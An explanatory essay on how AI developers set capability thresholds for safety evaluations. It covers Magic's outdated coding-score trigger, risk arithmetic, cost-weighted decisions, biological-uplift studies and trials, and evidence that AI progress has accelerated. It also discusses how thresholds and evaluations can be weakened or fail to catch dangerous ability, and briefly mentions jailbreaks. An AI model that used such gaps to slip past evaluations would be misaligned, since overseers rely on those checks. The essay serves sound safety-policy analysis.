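# Choosing capability thresholds for AI evaluations when past results are a poor guide

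## What a capability threshold is and why past scores can mislead

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer of an AI model must add stronger safeguards or halt. The ability might be guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, or breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. Developers test new models for such abilities, usually before release, and compare the results with the threshold.

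The practice of setting capability thresholds dates from 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models, found them in nine of the twelve safety policies that companies had published by March 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's SB-53 now requires large developers to publish such policies and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Where a developer sets its thresholds therefore matters a good deal. Earlier test scores are the natural guide for that decision, but they can mislead.

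### Magic's 50% trigger

In 2024, Magic, a company that builds AI models for programming, published a policy promising to develop detailed tests for four dangers before it deployed frontier coding models. The dangers were cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy and sustain themselves, and possibly help with biological weapons. Magic chose an unusually simple sign that a model had reached that level, a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench. This test uses competitive programming problems and checks whether the program a model writes produces the expected output. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* page lists 1,055 items in it.

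Magic chose the number by looking at the best public scores at the time. In reasoning that Stelling and colleagues quote, Magic treats LiveCodeBench as representative of coding ability and compares its own models with publicly available ones, with private benchmarks as an alternative measure. This makes sense because a model that does no better than publicly available ones is unlikely to create a new danger, while one that does clearly better might.

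A score of 50% is no longer close to the frontier. In June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) reported 87.7% on version 6 of LiveCodeBench for its model MAI-Thinking-1, which it places among the strongest models of similar size. The figure is the developer's own, and the test's problems have changed between versions, so the rise from 50% to 87.7% is only a rough measure of progress.

The threshold also had a more basic flaw from the start. It reflected how well the best models performed in 2024, and nothing in the reasoning connected it to any of the four dangers. To Magic's credit, it published a number, so outsiders can see that the threshold became outdated. METR found that only Magic and xAI relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A threshold described in vaguer terms could have become outdated without anyone noticing.

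### From a harm to a test score

The usual method for setting a capability threshold starts with the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a developer can do this. The developer first specifies the harm, the period and the chains of causes to consider, for example deaths from biological attacks within a year. It then sets a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and size of that harm. Next, it builds a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to the harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.

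Older industries have such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI developers cannot simply copy these figures, because limits differ between industries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly probabilities from one in a million down to one in 100 billion. METR observed in 2025 that there was no consensus on an acceptable level of risk from AI. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining such a level.

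The arithmetic of the middle steps is simple enough. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. What matters is the harm that an AI model adds, so they subtract a baseline. A baseline is the level or pace against which one compares a new result; here it is the harm that attackers would do without AI.

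In an invented example, attackers make 2,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, so the baseline damage is $100 million a year. If society will tolerate another $50 million a year, and AI changes neither the number of attempts nor the damage from each success, the success rate can rise to at most 1.5%. Each attack has several phases, all of which must succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of each phase's probability given that the earlier phases succeeded. A model that raises one phase's probability from 20% to 30%, and leaves the others unchanged, raises the overall success rate from 1% to 1.5%. The capability threshold in this example is therefore enough help to raise success at that phase from 20% to 30%.

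Koessler and colleagues stop at the capability, but a developer still has to choose a test score to represent it, and this is the weakest step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the tests as proxy tasks and notes that the thresholds behind them can be abstract. For example, before anyone can measure whether a model "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm with a bioweapon, someone has to define how much is meaningful. Anterola and colleagues use benchmark scores as indicators and map them to the quantities in the risk model, but they describe their own values for cyberattacks as illustrative and find too little evidence to give a number for biological weapons. Even their baseline is uncertain, since they estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.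 Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate.

For these reasons Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform the choice of capability thresholds without settling it, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design. (Some developers take the performance of human experts as their mark instead.)

The meaning of a threshold score depends on the kind of test. LiveCodeBench, as Magic used it, is close to a rule-out test, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability but not that it has one. A model that cannot write a short contest program is unlikely to carry out a cyberattack alone, but a model that writes such programs easily may still fail to navigate a real network.

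A model's failure on a rule-out test is reassuring only if the testers did elicitation well, meaning that they used prompts, tools, software and computing time to get the model to show its full ability. If better tools add 15 points to the same model's score three months later, the earlier failure ruled out very little. Seven of the twelve policies that METR surveyed contained a commitment about elicitation.

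The opposite problem is saturation, when the best models score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists LiveCodeBench as unsaturated, though a model scoring 87.7% has only about 12 points left to gain. Once every serious model passes a rule-out test, it no longer rules anything out, and the developer has to find a harder one.

### Fixed and moving anchors

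A developer that cannot work out what score would indicate a risk of harm may instead set its threshold by comparison with other models, as Magic did. Magic's threshold stayed at 50% while models' scores rose, so ordinary models would eventually have reached it, along with exceptional ones.

A moving anchor avoids this. The EU AI Act uses one in its test of whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. So does a British government definition. Koessler and colleagues note that an earlier version referred to "today's most advanced models", and that the government later dropped "today's" so that the frontier shifts as models improve. Such a comparison needs no estimate of harm, and it directs scrutiny to the models people know least about.

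A threshold set relative to other models can rise as models become more dangerous. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a score of 100, and a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that beats the best rival by 5 points. When the best rival scores 60, the trigger is 65. Once the best rival reaches 105, the trigger is 110, so a model at 108 needs no extra safeguards. The EU comparison can fail in a similar way. A model at 100 counts as advanced when the frontier is at 100, but if the frontier reaches 140 two years later, a new model at 100 no longer counts, even though it can do everything the first one could.

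That would be harmless if defences had improved in the meantime, and sometimes they will have. Koessler and colleagues list society's preparedness as one of the factors that determine risk. But comparing a model with other models doesn't show whether defences have improved, so someone would need to check that separately. The comparison also makes each developer's standard depend on what the others do. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against their competitors could collectively weaken their standards, and Koessler and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

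Mixed rules do better. The EU AI Act also includes a fixed threshold, classifying a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Computing power is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer study, but at least this threshold does not change when a competitor releases a stronger model. A template policy from METR instead lets a developer rely on cheap tests while its models stay well behind the frontier "or any hazardous AI models". The quoted phrase keeps the comparison tied to danger even after all frontier models have become dangerous.

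### When the record gives no guide

Both sorts of anchor rely on past results, which can mislead in more than one way. Sometimes the test is too new to show a trend. In June 2025, researchers from eight universities released LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder relative of the test that Magic used, with 584 problems from leading contests. According to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*, the best models solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones without external tools. The zero is especially hard to interpret, because a model that narrowly misses every hard problem gets the same score as one that makes no progress on any of them. The researchers also argued that earlier tests suffered from contamination, meaning that the problems had appeared in the models' training data, so some older scores may be unreliable too.

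Sometimes the test is old and the pace of progress has changed. Suppose the best score has risen by 10 points a year, and a new model lands 8 points above the trend line. If the shift is passing, the next models fall back to the old line, and a developer that rewrote its forecasts did so needlessly. A lasting shift can be a one-off rise in level, which keeps later models 8 points above the old line, or a change of pace, which carries them further and further from it. These cases look alike on the day of the jump, but statistical tests for a change of pace can separate them, given enough later models. Anterola and colleagues base their threshold for automated AI research on this idea. Instead of calculating harm, they establish a baseline trend in AI progress and look for a model that breaks it.

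A single high or low score may also mislead because the testers have not yet accounted for elicitation, errors in the test and short-term noise. The settled level is the value that a score approaches once they have done so. A new model's first score is therefore not directly comparable with an old model's settled level.

Thresholds are hardest to set for abilities that no model has yet had. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators set limits using empirical data on failures that engineers understand well. AI has no comparable history. If every model so far has fallen short of the dangerous level, we would expect no disasters whether that level is close or far away, so their absence is little reassurance. Stelling and colleagues add that other industries became safer by learning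 from accidents, but some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no second attempt. Koessler and colleagues suggest gathering data on near misses and small-scale harm, which would help, but mostly with dangers that grow gradually out of lesser ones.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

A developer in this position will not know for certain whether a model has reached the dangerous level. It can still decide when to act, by comparing the costs of two mistakes. A false alarm brings safeguards or delay that nobody needed; call its cost C_false. A miss lets a dangerous model go ahead without safeguards; call its cost C_miss. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the dangerous level. Acting then carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_false, and waiting carries one of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

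p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once p, the probability of danger, exceeds 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the developer should act once p exceeds 1%. A developer that waits until danger is more likely than not is treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm, which few people would defend for a biological weapon.

Both costs should include only what the mistake adds to the cost of the right decision. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, acting saves half as much, so the ratio falls from nine to 4.5 and the limit rises to about 18%. Because this higher limit can make waiting look better when safeguards are weak, the developer should also consider a stronger response, such as a halt, which has its own pair of costs.

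The rule still requires moral judgments, but it puts them in one ratio, where people can debate them. Koessler and colleagues mention judgments about how much to value a human life and how cautious to be when uncertainty is high. Many industries lean towards caution and require further reductions in risk until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to estimate a low probability p, so Koessler and colleagues propose outside assessors and checks by regulators.

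### The safety margin

Tests take place at intervals, and models improve in between. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the present remedy: developers set a buffer, either in months or in "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms), and choose a pass condition that lies that far short of the full threshold. In terms of a score, the rule is

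trigger = danger level − growth before the next test − measurement error

Suppose danger begins at a score of 100 on a hypothetical test, scores grow by 10 points a year, tests are six months apart, and the measurement error is 4 points. The trigger is then 100 − 5 − 4 = 91, which allows for 5 points of growth between tests and 4 points of error. If growth doubles to 20 points a year, the trigger falls to 86, but the developer can bring it back to 91 by testing every three months. If safeguards take three months to build after a score reaches the trigger, the developer has to allow for nine months of growth instead of six, and at the original pace the trigger drops to 88.5.

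The allowance for error implicitly depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, subtracting 4 leaves about a 16% chance that the model will have reached 100 by the next test. Under the cost rule, that allowance is right for someone who thinks a miss is a little more than five times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad would subtract about 9 points, which puts the trigger near 86 even at the original pace.

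The growth figure is the least reliable of the three because it comes from past scores, which may no longer be a good guide. The two tools can be used together here. Suppose a model now scores 88 and the latest scores suggest that the pace of growth has doubled, but nobody knows whether the faster pace will last. At the old pace, the model would reach 93 by the next test, with about a 4% chance that its true level is 100 or more. At the doubled pace, it would reach 98, and the chance would be about 31%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once it thinks the probability that the faster pace will last is above roughly 22%.

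## Biological risk: thresholds set by expert performance and forecast harm

Developers have no record of AI-assisted biological attacks to show how capable a model must be to be dangerous, but they largely agree on what a threshold should describe. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety, its member companies set the threshold, with slight variations, at the point where a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use.

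The Forum points out that "significantly" has no agreed meaning. The definition also doesn't specify a test score. Without a past record to rely on, developers and researchers compare models with human experts, ask forecasters how much harm a given ability would cause, and measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with a model than without one.

### Expert scores

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners, against two thresholds defined in the model's *System Card* (2026). A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 when it can significantly help stronger groups, such as teams with expert backing, to make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes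 such as COVID-19. For each test, Anthropic also named a result it would treat as a sign of "notable capability".

| Test | Notable level | Claude Opus 4.6 (previous model) | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | above 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.483 | 0.574 |
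| Predicting and designing genetic sequences | average above the 75th percentile of 57 people | lower than Mythos Preview on average | above the level on both parts |
| Protocols that biologists write with the model's help | fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of 18 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

The experts' average is the easiest of these levels to interpret. Mythos Preview scored 2.6 times the average of experts who took the same test. But Opus 4.6 had already scored 2.2 times that average, so by April 2026 the level could not be used to distinguish one new model from the next.

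The 0.80 threshold for the long tasks is a round number, not a human score. On the first task, Opus 4.6 fell just short of it and Mythos Preview just passed. Anthropic reports the best score from several versions of the model saved during training, which tends to overstate ability a little. That is the right way to err when the aim is to rule out danger, but a gap of 0.02 is no reason to think that only one of the models is dangerous.

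The sequence task came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company that has given it to 57 people since 2018, all from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They spent at most two to three hours on it. Each model made eight attempts, with a two-hour limit on its use of tools. The data are unpublished, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. Mythos Preview's average score exceeded the 75th percentile of human scores in design and the 90th in prediction, but did not exceed the best person's score in either. These percentiles depend on who took the test. About 14 people in this group scored above the 75th percentile, but the same score might have beaten everyone in a group of 57 undergraduates.

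A model can outscore experts on all of these tests without being dangerous, because the tests cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. Anthropic's protocol trial shows that a high score can leave out much of even the written work. Biologists trained to PhD level, but without weapons expertise, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult published procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 such errors on average, more than twice the notable level, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

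These groups were small, so modest differences between models mean little. In an earlier trial, ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the ten who used Opus 4.6, though the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

A test score alone also cannot determine how much a model adds to the probability of a successful attack, because that depends on every phase of the attack. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of producing a workable plan and changes nothing else. The probability of a successful attack doubles too, but it could rise from one in a million to two in a million, or from 1% to 2%, depending on how hard the later phases are. A test of planning would give the same score in both cases.

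Expert scores are more useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities than for confirming them. In *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (Transformer, January 2025), Lawrence Chan of METR says developers had implicitly relied on low scores to justify releasing their models, an argument they can no longer make once models pass.

By April 2026 Anthropic had largely reached that point. It had dropped the biology tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated, and its tests of AI research ability were saturated too, so it relied more on expert judgement. More than a dozen specialists graded the help they got from Mythos Preview on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it is comparable to a world-leading expert. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1. For CB-2,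 it looks for a 4 from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three. The median grade was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

The grades therefore met the CB-1 level, while the protocol trial fell short of its own threshold. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1, but applied the safeguards anyway, including classifiers that screen conversations in real time. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2 because its strategic judgement and open-ended scientific reasoning were weak. Under the cost rule, anyone who thinks a miss is much worse than a false alarm would make the same CB-1 decision, although Anthropic gives no probability or ratio of costs.

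### Forecast harm

Forecasters can estimate the harm that an expert score doesn't measure, much as expert estimates can turn cyber scores into risk. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments ("superforecasters"), how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how the answer would change if AI models had achieved certain results by early 2026.

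The median expert estimated a yearly risk of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in virology experiments. Anthropic's questions with images come from the same test, but its threshold was the average expert's performance, which is easier to match than the Institute's threshold of the best of five teams.

These answers are enough to set a threshold. The added risk is 1.2 percentage points a year, which comes to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year if an event kills at least 100,000 people. Anyone who finds that unacceptable should require stronger safeguards before a model matches the top team.

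The experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But a developer can't make screening mandatory, so it should not count the whole reduction when it decides whether its own safeguards are enough.

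The 1.5% probably overstates the effect of the test result alone. A forecaster who imagines a model matching top virologists by early 2026 is likely to imagine fast progress in other AI abilities too, and some of the extra risk comes from those abilities.

The forecasters were also wrong about timing. Most did not expect a model to match the top team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so in April 2025. A developer that had timed its safeguards to the median forecast would have introduced them more than five years late.

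The implications of that mistake for the estimate of harm are less clear. People who underrate AI progress may also underrate its consequences, in which case 1.5% is too low. Or the test may have been easier for a model than they assumed, so that passing it means less than they thought and 1.5% is too high. Five years without such an epidemic would tell us very little about whether the yearly risk was 1.5% or 0.3%, because the chance of such a period would be about 93% in the first case and about 98.5% in the second.

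### Measured uplift

A more direct approach is to give a model to novices and see what they can do with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 77 of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to leading language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with language models blocked. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The models ran without their safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used the models.

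The trial's main outcome, fixed before it began, was the number of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so this result alone is compatible with almost anything from a large hindrance to a large benefit.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this trial had.

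The researchers combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. Participants with language models also got further on average, and their completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

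A result of "no significant difference" does not show that a model is safe. Whether this trial shows that the models fell short of a threshold depends on how large an effect the developer counts as "significant". If the developer counts a tripling of success on a typical task, the trial is good evidence that the models fell short, because 3 lies above the interval. If it counts a doubling, the trial is inconclusive, because the interval includes both a doubling and no effect.

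The interval can still inform a decision. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures well, the probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 13%. Someone who thought a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would act above 10%, so this inconclusive trial would justify safeguards. Someone who thought a miss only five times as bad would wait, because they would act only above about 17%.

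An attack also involves several tasks, and an AI model's help could compound across them. If it multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the overall chance by about 2.7. The trial shows no sign of this compounding, since the same statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But the trial left out important parts of a real project, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and an AI model could help more or less with those than with the tasks tested.

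The results also date quickly. Participants used models from summer 2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available partway through. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic was about to start using an early version of Mythos Preview internally. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since both models and people's skill with them will improve. The upper limit of 2.62 is therefore weak evidence about a model from 2026.

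Despite these weaknesses, the trial is a useful check on expert scores. The novices could use o3, which had already matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but access to it and other models did not measurably raise the number who finished. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers, particularly on the task that required models to analyse genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Novices may also not recognise wrong answers that an expert would discard. The gap between models' test scores and what novices achieve with them may narrow as people get better at using models, so a developer can't assume that it will always offer protection.

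### From a trial result to a threshold

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked people to predict the trial's results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the 77 respondents gave median forecasts of 27% success with language models and 12% without. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%. Forecasters had therefore expected high test scores later than they came, and practical help sooner. Setting a threshold as if a test score directly measured practical help would repeat the mistake of expecting that help too soon.

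These respondents gave a median risk of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The earlier panel had given the same figure for a world without a model that matched top virologists, but such a model existed by the time these respondents answered. The comparison is loose because the people and the question differed somewhat, but it is a reason to doubt that passing the test had raised the risk fivefold. The respondents also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the results, 26 people lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 made no change.

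Parry and colleagues then asked about hypothetical future trials, and the answers connect a measurable ability with the risk of harm. The median risk estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the language-model group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. Suppose society will tolerate an added risk of 0.2 percentage points a year, or at least 200 expected deaths if the outbreak kills 100,000. Linear interpolation between the first two estimates then puts the capability threshold at a 15% success rate, where the risk is 0.5%.

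These steps lead from a risk threshold to a capability threshold, and each is uncertain. The tolerance is a moral choice, the link to harm is the median of widely varying opinions, and a trial of the same size could not measure the success rate precisely. If 15% of 77 people succeeded, the 95% interval would run from roughly 7% to 23%. A developer that wanted a margin for error might set its trigger nearer 7%, but novices in this trial achieved about that rate with the internet alone, so a larger trial would help more than a lower trigger.

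### The baseline year

Every measure of uplift also depends on what people could have done without the new model. The Frontier Model Forum found that company policies used different baselines as of May 2025. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with online resources from 2023, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools. Anthropic still used its 2023 baseline when it assessed Mythos Preview.

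The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. In a hypothetical example, 5% of novices succeed at a task with the tools of 2021, 8% with those of 2023, and 15% with those of 2025, which include earlier AI models. A new model raises success to 20%. Its uplift is fourfold against the 2021 baseline, 2.5-fold against 2023, and about 1.3-fold against 2025. If the threshold is a twofold uplift, the model crosses it against the 2021 and 2023 baselines but not against 2025, although novices can do the same things with the model in each case.

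If the baseline moves every year, a large change can accumulate without triggering a threshold. Suppose each year's models make novices 1.3 times as successful as the last year's did. Nobody ever measures a doubling, yet after five years novices succeed 3.7 times as often. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" and sees a fixed baseline year as a way to prevent it. Thresholds set relative to other models have the same weakness.

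The Forum warns that a baseline fixed to one year may prove too inflexible as the wider risk changes. It also becomes harder to test against over time, because nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021. Hong and colleagues let their control group use the internet of 2025 but blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search engines. The group therefore had recent videos and web pages but not the chatbots that an actual novice in 2025 would have had. If the control group had also had chatbots, the measured uplift would presumably have been close to zero, since both groups would have had much the same tools.

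There is still a good argument for using a recent baseline to decide whether to release a particular model. If equally capable models are already public without safeguards, withholding another prevents little additional harm. But a recent baseline doesn't measure how much AI as a whole has added to the danger. A developer could use a baseline from a fixed year to decide whether an ability calls for safeguards, and separately report the uplift over current tools as evidence of how much its own safeguards can still achieve.

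## The Epoch Capabilities Index: was the speed-up of 2024 passing or lasting?

The choice of baseline matters just as much when a threshold concerns the pace of progress. A developer might promise to add safeguards or halt if models start improving at twice the usual rate, because that could mean AI has begun to speed up AI research. To apply this rule, the developer needs a measure of ability that covers several years and has to decide what the usual rate is.

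Single tests rarely last long before they saturate, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines many of them into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The old pace is still the right baseline if the speed-up was passing, but if it was lasting, a developer that keeps that baseline will find ordinary progress close to its limit every year. More than two years of later scores favour a lasting change, at least in the mathematics and programming that such tests mostly cover.

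### One scale for many tests

The index uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D is the test's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the test's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

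For example, Epoch AI estimates the same difficulty, 145.4, for two different tests. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ability of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML it is about 0.37, which gives 59%. The formula can also estimate a model's ability from its score. If one model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and another scores 59% on WeirdML, both have an estimated ability of 150, even though they took no test in common.

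Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch AI uses all the scores to estimate them together with the models' abilities. This works only if enough models take several of the same tests. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near the extremes are little help in estimating its ability.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI defines it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A pace of 15 points a year therefore means nothing on its own, but readers can compare it with an earlier pace on the same scale.

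Even that comparison assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. By the formula, a five-point gain from 140 to 145 raises a model's expected score on ARC-AGI from 25% to 48%, while a gain from 160 to 165 raises it from 96% to 98%. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, objects that such equal steps come from the modelling assumptions. It compares them with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This is a good reason not to read "twice the pace" too literally. It matters less for whether the pace changed around a particular date, because a distortion of the scale could produce such a change only if it set in at just the level models had reached by then.

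### How soon an acceleration would show

The index grew out of work by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which Google DeepMind funded. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and test. It found that the best models had improved by an average of 0.55 units a year since 2023, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. On the paper's original scale, GPT-5 is 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That gap is now 20 ECI points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year.

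The researchers also simulated an acceleration to see how soon it could be detected. In the simulation, models improve steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while new tests get harder at a constant rate. Each model takes a random quarter of the tests, and its scores include some noise. The researchers estimated abilities from these simulated scores and fitted a line with one bend to the strongest models. They counted an acceleration as detected when the slope ratio, the recent pace divided by the earlier one, exceeded a set limit.

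With moderate noise and all models speeding up, this method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise affected the delay most. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The method was quick to detect accelerations partly because it was so easily triggered. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

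An alarm this unreliable can still affect a decision. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% probability that the pace has doubled, and the alarm goes off. Even if the method never misses a real doubling, the alarm multiplies the odds by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which raises the probability to 12%. Under the cost rule, that is just high enough to justify acting if the developer thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

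On real data, Ho and colleagues found that the pace rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2. A developer that had promised to act when the pace doubled would have done nothing, even though the estimate fell short of doubling by far less than its uncertainty.

### A jump or a faster pace

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* extended the analysis to cover December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that set a new record and again fitted a line with one bend. The best fit placed the bend at 8 April 2024, with a pace of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of about 1.9. When Epoch AI resampled the data, 90% of the estimates of the ratio fell between 1.3 and 3.1, and the date of the bend ranged from March 2023 to August 2024.

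A few lucky scores could produce a bend like this, and so could a single large advance. If the scores were lucky, later models would return to the old line. For the single advance, suppose models jump by 7 points and then go on improving at 8 points a year. A line that can bend but not jump has to climb steeply to reach the later scores. A 7-point jump spread over the 19 months between the bend and the last record looks like an extra 4 points a year.

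A jump of about this size did occur. In a later Epoch AI table, which uses data from 1 September 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.0 in June 2024. On 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 135.8, and o1-mini, which scored 136.6. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At the old pace, the record would have risen by less than 2 points in those 12 weeks.

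Later records show whether the pace changed as well. The table below compares them with what we would expect if the pace had stayed at 8 points a year, with and without the jump.

| Date | Old pace, no jump | Jump, then old pace | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 139 | 144 | 150.0 (GPT-5) |
| June 2026 | 146 | 151 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| September 2026 | 148 | 152 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |

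The gap between the actual records and the third column grew from 6 points in August 2025 to 12 in June 2026 and 15 in September 2026. We would expect a growing gap if the pace had changed. If the only change had been a one-off rise in level, the records would have stayed close to the third column.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more formally by back-testing eight kinds of curve. The researchers fitted each curve to the scores up to a certain date, forecast the scores for the next six months, and compared the forecasts with the actual scores. They then moved the date forward by one model and repeated the test. On the ECI, on METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete, and on an index of mathematics tests, the best forecasts overall came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning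 models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The report therefore leaves open whether the new pace is steady or still increasing.

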